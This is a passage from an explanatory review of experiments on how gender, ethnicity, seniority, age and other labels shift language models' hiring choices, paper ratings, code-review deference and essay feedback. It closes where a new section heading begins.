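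Most models also recommended women for jobs with lower advertised wages than the jobs they recommended men for. The difference was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and 57% for Ministral, converted from the paper's logarithmic units. The earlier Llama 3 recommended women for jobs with wages about 16% higher. A model can therefore recommend equal numbers of men and women and still recommend women for lower-paid jobs.

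Llama 3.1's recommendations followed gender stereotypes. It was more likely to recommend the woman if the advertisement mentioned empathy, typing or flexible hours, and the man if it mentioned supervision, advanced programming or night shifts. About 2% of the advertisements explicitly requested a man or a woman, and the models mostly followed these requests.

The role given to the recruiter made an even bigger difference. Llama 3.1 recommended women in 11% of cases when prompted to be disagreeable and in more than 95% when prompted to be very open to new experience. A company that gives its hiring assistant a personality for style may unintentionally change whom the assistant recommends.

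Both large audits tested Llama 3.1 8B, with opposite results. It slightly favoured women when it judged American profiles one at a time, and favoured men when it had to choose between Mr. X and Ms. X for Indian jobs. The model's generation can't explain the difference, because both audits used the same model. The audits also differed in country, type of job, amount of information and whether the model had to choose between two people, so they don't show which of these was responsible.

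The mix of occupations could explain some of the conflict between audits. In the *PNAS* experiment, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but models scored women lower in some mostly male occupations and higher in some mostly female ones. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, as saying that in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. He points out that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation.

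Rozado's CV study found a milder version of this pattern. The models favoured women in every profession, though not significantly for carpenters. The preference was stronger in professions that employ more women (correlation 0.48). An audit that covers mostly nurses and teachers could therefore find a much larger advantage for women than an audit of the same model that covers mostly builders.

### Sorting groups into jobs from early results

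All of these experiments start each decision in a new conversation, so they measure preferences a model already has. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models form new preferences over a series of decisions. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a psychology experiment in which the player is a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City. Applicants come from four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, so the model can't have learned any stereotypes about them in training.

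The game has 40 rounds, which all take place in the same conversation:

1. The model sees a vacancy for one of 20 jobs, such as doctor, banker, receptionist or janitor.
2. It chooses one of four applicants, about whom it knows only that there is one from each group.
3. It learns whether the person suited the job, and earns a point if so.

The applicants have the same 90% chance of success in every job, but the researchers don't give the model this information. They sorted the jobs into four types by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. They then measured how strongly the model's choices linked each group to one type, using an index that reaches 2 when every group has its own job type.

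Human players in the original experiment scored 0.84. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the models scored about 65% higher. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and more capable models sorted the groups more strongly than older ones. The most recent models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

A simple rule shows how this can happen without any prejudice at the start. Suppose a player estimates a group's chance of success in a type of job as

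(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

and always hires from the group with the highest estimate. A group that nobody has tried starts at 0.50. If an Aima fails as a doctor, the estimate for the Aima drops to 0.33, and the player turns to another group. If a Reku then succeeds, the estimate for the Reku rises to 0.67, and the player has no reason to try anyone else while they keep succeeding, which they do nine times out of ten.

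Every group in this game is equally good, so the habit doesn't lower the player's score, and a model that only maximizes points has no incentive to stop. But the Aima lose any chance of becoming doctors because of one person's bad luck.

The habit also prevents models from discovering real differences. In another version of the experiment, each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did no better after 80 rounds.

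Wu and colleagues found similar sorting when models placed refugees in Canadian cities and assigned conscripts to military camps. In the refugee version, adding relevant details about each person helped more than adding irrelevant ones. Age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The counselling study found a similar effect with grades and attendance.

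Asking the model to be fair helped only sometimes. A bonus for variety worked far better. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 ÷ (1 + earlier hires from the same group in that type of job)

so the first Aima in a type of job was worth a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models except Gemini sorted the groups less than human players with the same bonus did. The drawback is that if groups really differ, for example because of their education, the bonus can reduce the number of successful hires.

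Real employers don't learn within seconds whether a new employee suits the job, and they know more about applicants than a village name. The experiment matters most for assistants that remember earlier decisions. If the manager's assistant keeps a record of who benefited from past courses, and the first two senior employees learned little, it might start recommending junior ones, although it had no such preference before. Swapping labels in fresh conversations would not detect this preference.

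### Correction or new unfairness

Many of the gaps in these studies favour women or Black applicants, whom employers have often discriminated against. People disagree about whether these gaps correct for that discrimination or are a new injustice. Rozado contrasts individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike whatever their group, with group fairness, which can mean treating similar people differently to make results more equal between groups.

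Gao and colleagues hold that, under individual fairness, a gap is wrong whoever gains from it, so they reject both the old preference for white applicants and the newer one for Black applicants. If a man loses a training place to an equally good colleague because of his name, his complaint doesn't depend on how employers treated other men in the past.

One argument for a correction is that if human recruiters still favour white-sounding names by 1.6 percentage points, a model that leans slightly the other way at an earlier stage could bring the final result closer to equality. Another is that when two candidates have the same grades, the one who had less help and faced more obstacles may be stronger.

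An opponent can reply that employers should consider the obstacles an applicant faced rather than the applicant's group, because many women and Black applicants had more advantages than many white men. Supporters of group fairness answer that CVs rarely mention obstacles, so an employer who reads only the CV will usually miss them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether group membership is an acceptable substitute for facts the employer doesn't have. The same question arose with the low-income label in schools, where a more specific fact could often replace the label.

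The measured gaps are poorly suited to correcting underrepresentation. Models favoured women most in professions where women are already common, and in the *PNAS* experiment they put women at a disadvantage in professions where women are rare. In the experiment described by VoxDev, models disadvantaged Black men and favoured white women. The gaps also vary between models, and nobody set their size or announced them. An employer who wanted to favour an underrepresented group could instead choose a rule openly, explain it and check that it was legal.

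A prompt is a crude way to apply such a rule. According to comments collected by SMC España, telling the models in the *PNAS* experiment to be neutral changed almost nothing, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. The original difference in scores was only about 2.7%, even in the most segregated occupations.

Equal treatment doesn't guarantee equal results either. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a course that requires a certificate, which 40 of the men and 20 of the women have. A model that follows the rule perfectly will accept 40% of the men and 20% of the women, and changing an applicant's gender label won't change its decision. Whether the result is fair depends on whether students really need the certificate for the course and on why fewer women have one.

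Some measures of group fairness even conflict with each other. Imagine that a model selects 80% of the suitable people in each of two groups, and that 80% of the people it selects from each group are suitable. By both measures it treats the groups equally. But suppose half the people in group A are suitable and only a fifth of those in group B. Out of 100 people in each group, the calculation is as follows:

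| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable people selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable people selected | 10 | 4 |
| Share of all unsuitable people selected | 20% | 5% |

An unsuitable person in group A is four times as likely to get through as one in group B. A model that makes any mistakes can't equalise all three rates while the groups differ in this way, so someone has to decide which rate matters most.

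Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, a selection method can be open to challenge if it selects one group at a much lower rate than another, even if it treats all applicants the same way. Lawyers call this difference in rates adverse impact. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used screening algorithms from the same supplier. About 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people were for positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group. Earlier research had found little adverse impact because it pooled all of the supplier's data, which hid the differences between positions.

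Rozado recommends hiding labels from the model while still monitoring outcomes for each group. Monitoring requires a record of who belongs to which group, which an employer can keep in a separate file that the model never receives. The employer can then check the outcomes for each type of job separately.

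## Experiments that vary seniority, rank or age

An employer can often leave gender and ethnicity out of a prompt without losing anything the model needs. Rank and age are harder to leave out, because job titles describe people's work and the dates on a CV reveal roughly how old they are. A manager deciding which of two employees gets a training place may well describe one as "senior" and the other as "58" without thinking of either detail as sensitive.

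### The same paper from a senior or junior author

Academic peer review is a good place to test a status label because the reviewer can judge the work itself. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine models read each paper in full and rated it from 1 to 10. The prompt presented the author either as a senior principal investigator (the head of a research group) or as an undergraduate. The author's name, the university and the text of the paper stayed the same.

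The researchers report the results in four groups, for accepted and rejected papers from stronger and weaker universities. These are the averages of the four groups:

| Model | Senior author rated higher | Undergraduate rated higher | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 43.7% | 4.0% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 32.5% | 1.2% | 66.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 29.0% | 6.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2% | 4.0% | 73.8% |
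| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 21.0% | 8.7% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 18.7% | 7.1% | 74.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 13.9% | 0.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3% | 0.4% | 93.3% |

Most ratings were the same whether the listed author was senior or an undergraduate. When they differed, the senior author usually got the higher rating. Across nine models and four groups, the senior author was rated higher more often than the undergraduate in 35 of 36 comparisons, and equally often in the other. With Mistral Small, the senior author got the higher rating for 22.2% to 44.4% of papers, depending on the group, and the undergraduate for at most 3.2%.

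Irrelevant changes of wording can raise or lower a rating, and the share of papers for which a model favours the undergraduate roughly indicates how often that happens. Compared with this baseline, the effect of rank is very clear in Mistral Small and weaker in the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, which in one group favoured the senior author for 17.5% of papers and the undergraduate for 14.3%.

The percentages don't show how much the ratings rose. In the examples the researchers print from their separate test of universities, nearly every gap is one point.

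Rank seemed to matter more when the university was weaker. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the senior author's share of wins was higher with a weaker university than with a stronger one. For rejected papers rated by Mistral Small, the share was 22.2% with the stronger university and 44.4% with the weaker one. A famous university may already make an undergraduate look competent, so a senior title adds less. However, the published percentages fit groups of 63 papers, exactly a quarter of the 252. If the papers were split that way, the stronger and weaker universities appeared on different papers, and differences between those papers could explain part of the result.

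### What a single score can hide

These results are hard ratings, the single scores that the models output. A model whose hard ratings don't change with rank may still be influenced by it. In the university experiment, Ministral 8B's hard ratings of accepted papers favoured the stronger university in only 4.3% of comparisons, against 68.6% for its soft ratings.

Llama 3.1 70B, the model that reacted least to rank, shows the same contrast. In comparisons on accepted papers, its hard ratings favoured the stronger university 1.7% of the time, while its soft ratings did so 56.8% of the time. The model could therefore slightly favour senior authors without changing the hard rating, which is the number a conference organiser sees.

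Changing the university also changed the author's name, because the researchers matched names to countries. The same paper might carry the name Liam Smith when it came from MIT and Mohammed Bekele when it came from the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Some of the university effect may therefore be an effect of nationality or ethnicity. The test of rank avoids this problem.

Small changes can still decide whether a conference accepts a paper. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold for each model, using its ratings of papers that named no author. With Gemini, adding an author from a stronger university moved 16.7% of papers from rejection to acceptance and 10.3% from acceptance to rejection. For an author from a weaker university, the figures were 10.3% and 17.5%. Naming any author evidently changes some decisions, so it is safer to compare the two kinds of university with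 each other. Their results differ by six or seven percentage points in each direction.

The researchers also tested a third sign of status, the author's publication record, by listing either 100 papers in top venues or none in the prompt. GPT-4o mini rated the prolific author higher for 41.3% of papers on average, nearly twice the figure for rank, and the unpublished author higher for 0.4%. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the prolific author for 19.0% of papers, three times its figure for rank. For Gemini, publications had a smaller effect (29.4%) than rank. An employer who tested only the word "senior" could miss a larger effect from a long list of achievements.

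A reviewer who can't rerun the experiments may reasonably trust an experienced researcher more. But the prompt also asked about originality and clarity, which readers can judge from the text, and the overall rating doesn't show which of these judgments the label changed.

### Engineers rating a junior colleague's code

Seniority also biases people's code reviews. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft software engineers to review four pieces of code each. Two of the supposed authors had the title "Level 1 Engineer" and two "Principal Engineer", a much higher grade. The researchers shuffled the code among the authors so that each piece appeared under both titles.

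The engineers rated the same code 0.15 standard deviations lower when it came from a junior author, and they rated the author's competence 0.18 standard deviations lower. These effects are small. If the competence ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a senior author would be higher than one of a junior author about 55% of the time. Senior reviewers were no harder on junior authors than junior reviewers were.

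However, the title had no detectable effect on recommendations. When the engineers imagined themselves as hiring managers, they were about equally likely to recommend junior and senior authors for a job. The study of Thomas and Jennifer Roan found a similar difference between judgments of ability and recommendations.

Two features of the experiment make the size of the effect uncertain. Reese and Skylar were always junior, and Leslie and Pat were always senior, so any effect of the names is mixed with the effect of rank. Also, when the researchers asked the engineers to choose the author's level from four options, only 48.1% of answers matched the title on the screen. The researchers think the engineers were judging the author's ability instead of recalling the title. The levels they chose correlated with their ratings of the code's quality at 0.414, compared with only 0.085 for the titles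 on the screen. If many engineers overlooked the title, its effect on those who noticed it may have been larger.

Butler and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference in real workplaces comes from this kind of bias. Earlier research on more than two million code reviews at Google found that senior engineers had 62% lower odds of meeting strong resistance from a reviewer than junior engineers did. Some of that gap may reflect better code. To compare it with their own result, the researchers converted the odds ratio of 0.38 into standard deviations:

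d = ln(0.38) × √3 ÷ π ≈ −0.53

The title's effect in their experiment was 0.18, about a third of the gap at Google. The two studies measured different things at different companies, and the researchers treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, it suggests that much of that gap could have causes other than the label, such as real differences in the work.

These studies can't show whether models or people react more strongly to rank. The peer-review experiment counts how often a rating changed, while the Microsoft experiment measures the average change. The material being judged is also very different, with research papers in the first and a few lines of code in the second.

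### Titles given to the models themselves

Software that uses several models often gives them roles, such as a junior assistant that drafts an assessment and a senior reviewer that checks it. Barkett's film-review experiment tested six pairings of models, with about 500 trials each. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

| First model | Second model | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
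|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-4.1 nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal rank | GPT-4.1 nano, equal rank | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal rank | GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal rank | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, no rank given | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no rank given | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, junior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

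Between two copies of the same model, the senior title lowered deference by about 18 percentage points compared with equal rank, and the junior title raised it by about 15.

Barkett concludes that titles affect deference between equally capable models, but that differences in capability mostly override them. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, does not react to titles. It deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its title, while GPT-4.1 nano reacted strongly to being called senior in both pairings.

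The higher deference rates between different models may reflect more frequent initial disagreement rather than capability. A model can defer only if its first rating differs from its partner's, and two copies of one model probably agree at the start more often than two different models do. Counting only the trials that began with a disagreement would help separate the two explanations.

When a company uses one model to check another, the senior title could make the checking model less likely to correct its own mistaken assessment when the other model has the better answer.

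### How people have treated older workers

Research on age and training predates language models. In 1976, Benson Rosen and Thomas Jerdee used an in-basket exercise, in which participants play a manager dealing with letters and memos. The researchers varied the ages of the employees in the memos. Participants treated older employees less favourably, including in decisions about training.

People tend to stereotype older workers as harder to train and slower to adapt, but also as more reliable and loyal. Labelling someone as older could plausibly lower their chance of a training place and raise their chance of a job that requires dependability. Some later experiments on age found a disadvantage for older people, some found no difference and a few found an advantage.

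### Graduation dates and interviews

Many CVs reveal age only through dates. *Monocultural Biases* used dates as a proxy for age to test ten models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The model saw a vacancy and two applicants and had to choose one to interview. Each profile listed a name, job title, degree, university, graduation year and a few skills. The researchers changed one applicant's graduation year to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They ran each version 20 times, with that applicant first in ten runs and second in the other ten.

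Age bias here is the older applicants' interview rate minus the younger applicants' rate, after adjusting for how well the profiles matched the job. A negative number means older applicants did worse. Before post-training, the average gap was −2.1 percentage points. Post-training widened the gap by 3.6 points, to about −5.7.

After post-training, all ten models favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Post-training widened the gap in eight models and narrowed it slightly in Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5. IBM's Granite 4 went from no gap to 10 points. The effects on race and gender gaps were less consistent, and much of the average change in those gaps came from one or two unusual models.

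For one model, Olmo 3, the researchers could track the gap through post-training. It was 5.1 points at the start and 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It then changed little, ending at 9.3. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in the model's reliance on applicants' qualifications. With only one model, it's hard to tell whether the two changes usually occur together.

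Age had a modest influence compared with the applicants' qualifications. In the post-trained models, how well applicants' titles, degrees and skills matched the job explained 16.5% of the variation in interview rates on average, while race, gender and age together explained 1.6%. A gap of 5.7 points is still enough to matter to people who apply for many jobs.

Post-training also moved ratings against older applicants when the researchers asked the model to rate one applicant from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two. The average shift was only 0.075 points.

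### Rejection by nearly every model

If employers have different prejudices, an applicant unfairly rejected by one can try another. This helps less if the employers use models that make the same choices. *Monocultural Biases* counts an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose that person in fewer than half of the runs.

If each of the ten models independently rejected half the applicants, about 1.1% of applicants would be rejected by at least nine models, because 11 of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of decisions contain nine or more rejections. The actual figure was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

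Most of this increase came from closer agreement about who was better qualified. The correlation between two models' choices rose by an average of 0.38 once the researchers averaged out the effects of race, gender and age, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. So post-training can make models better at identifying strong applicants while leaving weaker ones with fewer alternatives.

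Although every group had the same qualifications, after post-training the models excluded an average of 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

All the models compared the applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy, so these percentages don't forecast how real job seekers would fare. Real job seekers face different competition at each employer, and someone who loses to a very strong rival at one may face weaker ones at another.

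### What models say about older workers in general

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, found a slight leaning in the opposite direction. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, two statements to agree or disagree with:

- "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers."
- "Organizations benefit more from hiring older workers than younger workers."

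The models answered in 12 languages, 30 times for each statement in each language. The score for an answer ran from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. The researchers combined the two averages as

score = (agreement with the first statement − agreement with the second) ÷ 2

so a negative score means a leaning towards older workers. Nine of the ten models had negative scores, from −0.09 to −0.77, and the tenth was close to zero. The average direction was the same in all 12 languages.

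A negative score doesn't mean that a model agreed with the second statement. In the table, negative numbers in the first two columns mean disagreement:

| Model | Younger workers benefit firms more | Older workers benefit firms more | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | −0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | −0.77 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | +0.07 |

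GPT-5.2 rejected both statements, the first more firmly than the second. Of the ten models, only Llama agreed on average with the second, that older workers benefit firms more. Guey and colleagues interpret the results as showing that most models supported the second statement and Llama rejected both. But their formula reverses the sign of the answers to the second statement, so a positive number there means disagreement. They mostly found that the models were more reluctant to criticise older workers than younger ones.

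This is compatible with the interview results, because a model may reject the general claim that younger workers are better and still pick the younger of two applicants. The statements mention age explicitly, which invites an answer about fairness, while a graduation year is one detail among many. A model can also disagree with both statements, but in the interview task it must reject one applicant.

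The two studies also tested different models, so differences in model size or developer could explain part of the contrast. Running both tests on the same models would settle that. Until then, a company should not take a model's unbiased answer about older workers as evidence of how it will assess a 58-year-old's CV.

### Names that sound old or young

A first name can suggest age even when a CV has no dates. *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) used 117 American names that survey respondents had associated with someone under 30 or over 45. For each of 30 jobs, six models chose between a candidate with an older-sounding name and one with a younger-sounding name. The two candidates had the same gender and race, and the prompt described their qualifications as identical.

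All six models mostly chose the older-sounding name for jobs where the typical worker is over 45, and five of them mostly chose the younger-sounding name for jobs where the typical worker is under 30. The sixth, a small DeepSeek model, mostly chose older-sounding names for both kinds of job. Kamruzzaman and Kim call the jobs with older workers "senior-dominant", a term that refers to age, not rank, and covers sewing machine operators as well as chief executives.

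The models also seemed to respond more to the age a name suggests than to the real average age of the people who have it. When the researchers sorted names by real average age, the pattern became weaker. For names that people place in the wrong age group, it disappeared, and the models tended to choose the younger candidate for every kind of job.

When the researchers asked for reasons, one reason Google's Gemma gave for choosing Donald over Hunter as chief executive was that names like Donald can signal experience and authority, even though the prompt described the two men as having the same experience. If people make similar associations, those associations may also have affected the Microsoft experiment, since Leslie and Pat probably sound older than Reese and Skylar.

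As with Mr. X and Ms. X, the models had almost nothing else to base a choice on. The experiment shows the direction of the association, but not how much a name would matter if the prompt also included two detailed employment records.

### Changing only the stated age

Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, wrote CVs typical of Mexico for six occupations, changed only the stated age and asked GPT-4o to score each one from 1 to 10. Older applicants scored slightly lower for technical or physically demanding work and slightly higher for caring professions.

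The effect also didn't grow steadily with age, so a test that compares only a 30-year-old with a 60-year-old could miss a penalty or advantage that appears at 45.

Changing only the age is less simple than it sounds, because a person's age is tied to the rest of the CV:

age = age at first job + years of work + years out of work

Cruz and colleagues wrote CVs that listed five to seven years of experience. A 30-year-old with six years of experience may have started work at 24, while a 55-year-old with the same CV started at 49, spent many years out of work or left earlier jobs off the list. A lower score for the older applicant could be a reaction to age or to the unexplained years.

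*Monocultural Biases* gave each profile a job title but no length of service, so a project engineer who graduated in 1996 could look either more experienced than one who graduated in 2018 or slower to win promotion. Adding experience with age would make the CVs more natural, but it would also give older applicants a better record. Researchers can run both versions. If older applicants do worse even with the extra experience, an unexplained gap in their work history can't be the reason.

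The effect of age can also differ between men and women. According to a summary by Guey and colleagues, a 2025 study in *Nature* by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found that ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified and presented women as younger and less experienced. If a model presents women as younger, a woman whose CV omits her age may be at a disadvantage for a job that demands experience.

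The interview experiment found little sign of an extra penalty for older women. In the post-trained models, the gap between older and younger white applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points between women and men. But those profiles stated the year of graduation, so the models could estimate age without relying on gender.

### What this means for a training place

None of these experiments had models decide who should get training or a mentor. The models rated papers and CVs, chose people to interview and judged general statements. The results can suggest what to test, but they don't predict the manager's answer.

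The peer-review results suggest that the word "senior" could lead a model to judge the same sales record more favorably. That would help the senior employee if a place on the course is a reward for good work, and the junior employee if the course is meant to fix weak performance.

The results on age are even less helpful. In interviews, post-trained models leaned towards younger applicants, and participants in Rosen and Jerdee's experiment were less willing to train older employees. A model might reach the same recommendation by arguing that a younger person has more years to use a new skill. But this depends on how long each employee stays. If a 58-year-old works until 65 and a 30-year-old leaves after three years, the older employee uses the training for more than twice as long.

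A direct test would have to vary rank and age separately, because "senior" can suggest both. The researcher could write four descriptions of the same employee, as a junior or senior worker aged 32 or 58, and keep length of service and results constant. Each version would compete with the same colleague for a training place, once listed first and once second.

The effect of age may depend on rank. A 58-year-old in a junior post could look like someone who has stopped progressing or like someone who has just changed career. The researcher should calculate the effect of age separately for the junior and senior versions before averaging them. It would also help to ask the model in separate conversations who needs the course most and who should get it. If "58" lowers a person's chance of getting the place but not their rated need, age is affecting the recommendation for some reason other than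 need.

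## Studies of the wording of reasons, feedback and advice

Most of the experiments described so far reduced a model's answer to a number, a letter or a name, because such answers are easy to compare. But a manager who asks a model which employee should get a training place will usually receive several sentences about each one. Two replies can recommend the same woman, while one calls her "a driven leader" and the other "a supportive colleague". Researchers have to compare whole texts to find out whether a label causes such differences.

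### From reference letters to word counts

This line of work on language models began with reference letters. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT to write letters for two 22-year-old students at the same university, Kelly ("female") and Joseph ("male"). ChatGPT praised Kelly's teamwork and called her a "well-liked member" of the academic community, while it called Joseph a "natural leader" and a "role model". It made up these descriptions, since the prompts didn't mention anything either student had done.

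Psychologists call words about leadership, ambition and assertiveness agentic, and words about warmth, helpfulness and cooperation communal. People who write reference letters tend to use more communal words for women and more agentic words for men, and readers generally consider candidates described in agentic words more employable. The simplest way to compare two sets of letters is to count how often each set uses words from a list of agentic words and a list of communal words.

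A list can find only the words that are on it. Wan and colleagues therefore also compared how common each word was in letters about men and women:

odds ratio = odds of the word in letters about men ÷ odds of the word in letters about women

If "ambitious" accounts for 30 of 1,000 adjectives about men and 10 of 1,000 about women, its odds ratio is (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (10 ÷ 990), or about 3.1. Sorting all the words by this ratio can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for.

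Word counts ignore context, so "she assisted the leader" counts as a mention of leadership. Other studies use a classifier to label each sentence as agentic or communal. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) used this method and found larger gaps between men and women in model-written professor reviews and reference letters than in human-written ones. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that Kaplan and colleagues found the same agentic and communal pattern in recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5.

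*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), however, counted agentic and communal words in German résumés written by models and found no broad difference between men and women. The résumés' wording could still signal gender in other ways, as wording did in the *PNAS* experiment.

The label can also affect the measuring tool. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) first tested three programs that rate how positive a text is on pairs of care records that differed only in the person's gender. One program gave the two versions significantly different scores, so he dropped it. If he had used it to score summaries written by language models, he might have attributed the program's bias to the models.

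### Feedback on the same essay

Feedback on school essays provides the clearest evidence that a label can change what a model comments on. *Marked Pedagogies* used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a rock formation on Mars that looks like a face. Two OpenAI models and two Llama models commented on each essay in the role of a middle-school English teacher. The prompt asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs. Some versions added one sentence about the student, such as "The student has an English language learner designation."

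To find the words that distinguished one set of comments from another, the researchers calculated a score for each word:

z = (log odds of the word with the label − log odds in the comparison) ÷ standard error

They kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual threshold for significance. They then concentrated on words that stood out in more than one model. These are some of the results:

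| Label | Comparison | More common with the label | Less common with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | No label | spelling, vocabulary, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, claim, reasoning |
| Learning disability | No label | try, great, let's, shorter, simpler | analysis, reasoning, compelling, specific |
| Does not meet academic standards | Exceeds academic standards | should, correct, error, unclear, proofread | consider, potential, nuanced, depth |

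When the prompt called the student an English language learner, the models mostly corrected grammar and spelling. When the prompt gave no label, they commented more on ideas, for instance by suggesting more specific evidence for a claim. The essays were the same, so the ones attributed to language learners contained no extra mistakes.

The models encouraged students labeled as having a learning disability in a friendly tone and advised them to write shorter, simpler sentences. They gave students labeled as low achievers brief corrections, such as "This sentence is unclear and contains a spelling error." They invited students labeled as high achievers to develop their arguments and consider objections.

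As with tutoring, some adjustment for a language learner is reasonable, and the prompt asked the models to respond to the student's needs. But the essay already shows how well the student writes. A student with good English and a weak argument would get too little help with the argument. The experiment didn't test whether the comments helped anyone improve, so harm to learning is plausible but unmeasured.

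The researchers also calculated what share of the words in the comments came from the 20 words most typical of each label. They left out very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Label | Share with no label | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Does not meet academic standards | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
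| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the 20 words from the same comments. But the label "female" changed the wording far less than the labels about learning or motivation did.

The models' feedback reflected stereotypes when prompts labeled students by ethnicity. Students labeled Hispanic were advised to use correct English and to consider family responsibilities as an example for an essay. Feedback for students labeled Black described their personal stories as "powerful" and encouraged them to write as leaders. Students labeled white got more advice about evidence and about avoiding the first person. Names alone had weaker and less consistent effects than explicit labels, so deleting an ethnicity field from a school's software should reduce these differences more than hiding names would.

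The findings on gender are harder to reconcile with other research. In *Marked Pedagogies*, comments for girls contained more tentative words such as "consider" and "may". Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, found that feedback for boys left them more choice ("you could explore"), while feedback for girls was more controlling ("you must"). Both studies used 600 essays, but Du, Borchers and Cukurova tested different models and used a prompt that placed John in an all-boys school and Emily in an all-girls school, so the type of school may also have influenced the feedback.

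Du and colleagues measured the overall difference between texts by converting each one into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the distance between two texts is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the embeddings. The description of the student significantly changed the feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not from Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. For GPT-5 mini, it added only about 0.007 to the average distance, compared with a distance of 0.161 between two sets of feedback on unchanged essays. The method can detect a small shift in meaning, but someone has to read the comments to find out what the shift was.

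### What a fixed answer would miss

Grades from A to D alone might not have revealed this effect, because a student could have received the same grade with and without the label even though the label replaced advice about evidence with advice about spelling.

Free text can also show what a model leaves out. Rickman made male and female versions of real records of 617 older people in the care of a London local authority. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both released in 2024, summarised both versions. In Gemma's summaries, the word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women.

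In one pair of summaries of the same record, Gemma wrote that Mr Smith had a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but that Mrs Smith was independent "despite her limitations". Both could be accurate, but a care manager who read only one might form a very different idea of how urgently the person needed help. Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure.

Gemma's summaries were more negative about men. This does not necessarily show a bias against men, because local authorities allocate care by need and a more negative summary may get a man more help. Similarly, describing an employee as "struggling" is unflattering but may get that employee the training place. Researchers therefore have to interpret the tone of a text in light of the decision it will inform.

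Labels don't always cause the differences between fixed answers and free text. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), models explained clinical cases with and without a list of possible answers. Their explanations used much more masculine language without the list, but this was true for female, male and gender-neutral patients alike. Much of the difference therefore didn't depend on the patient's gender.

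### Three judgments of the same person

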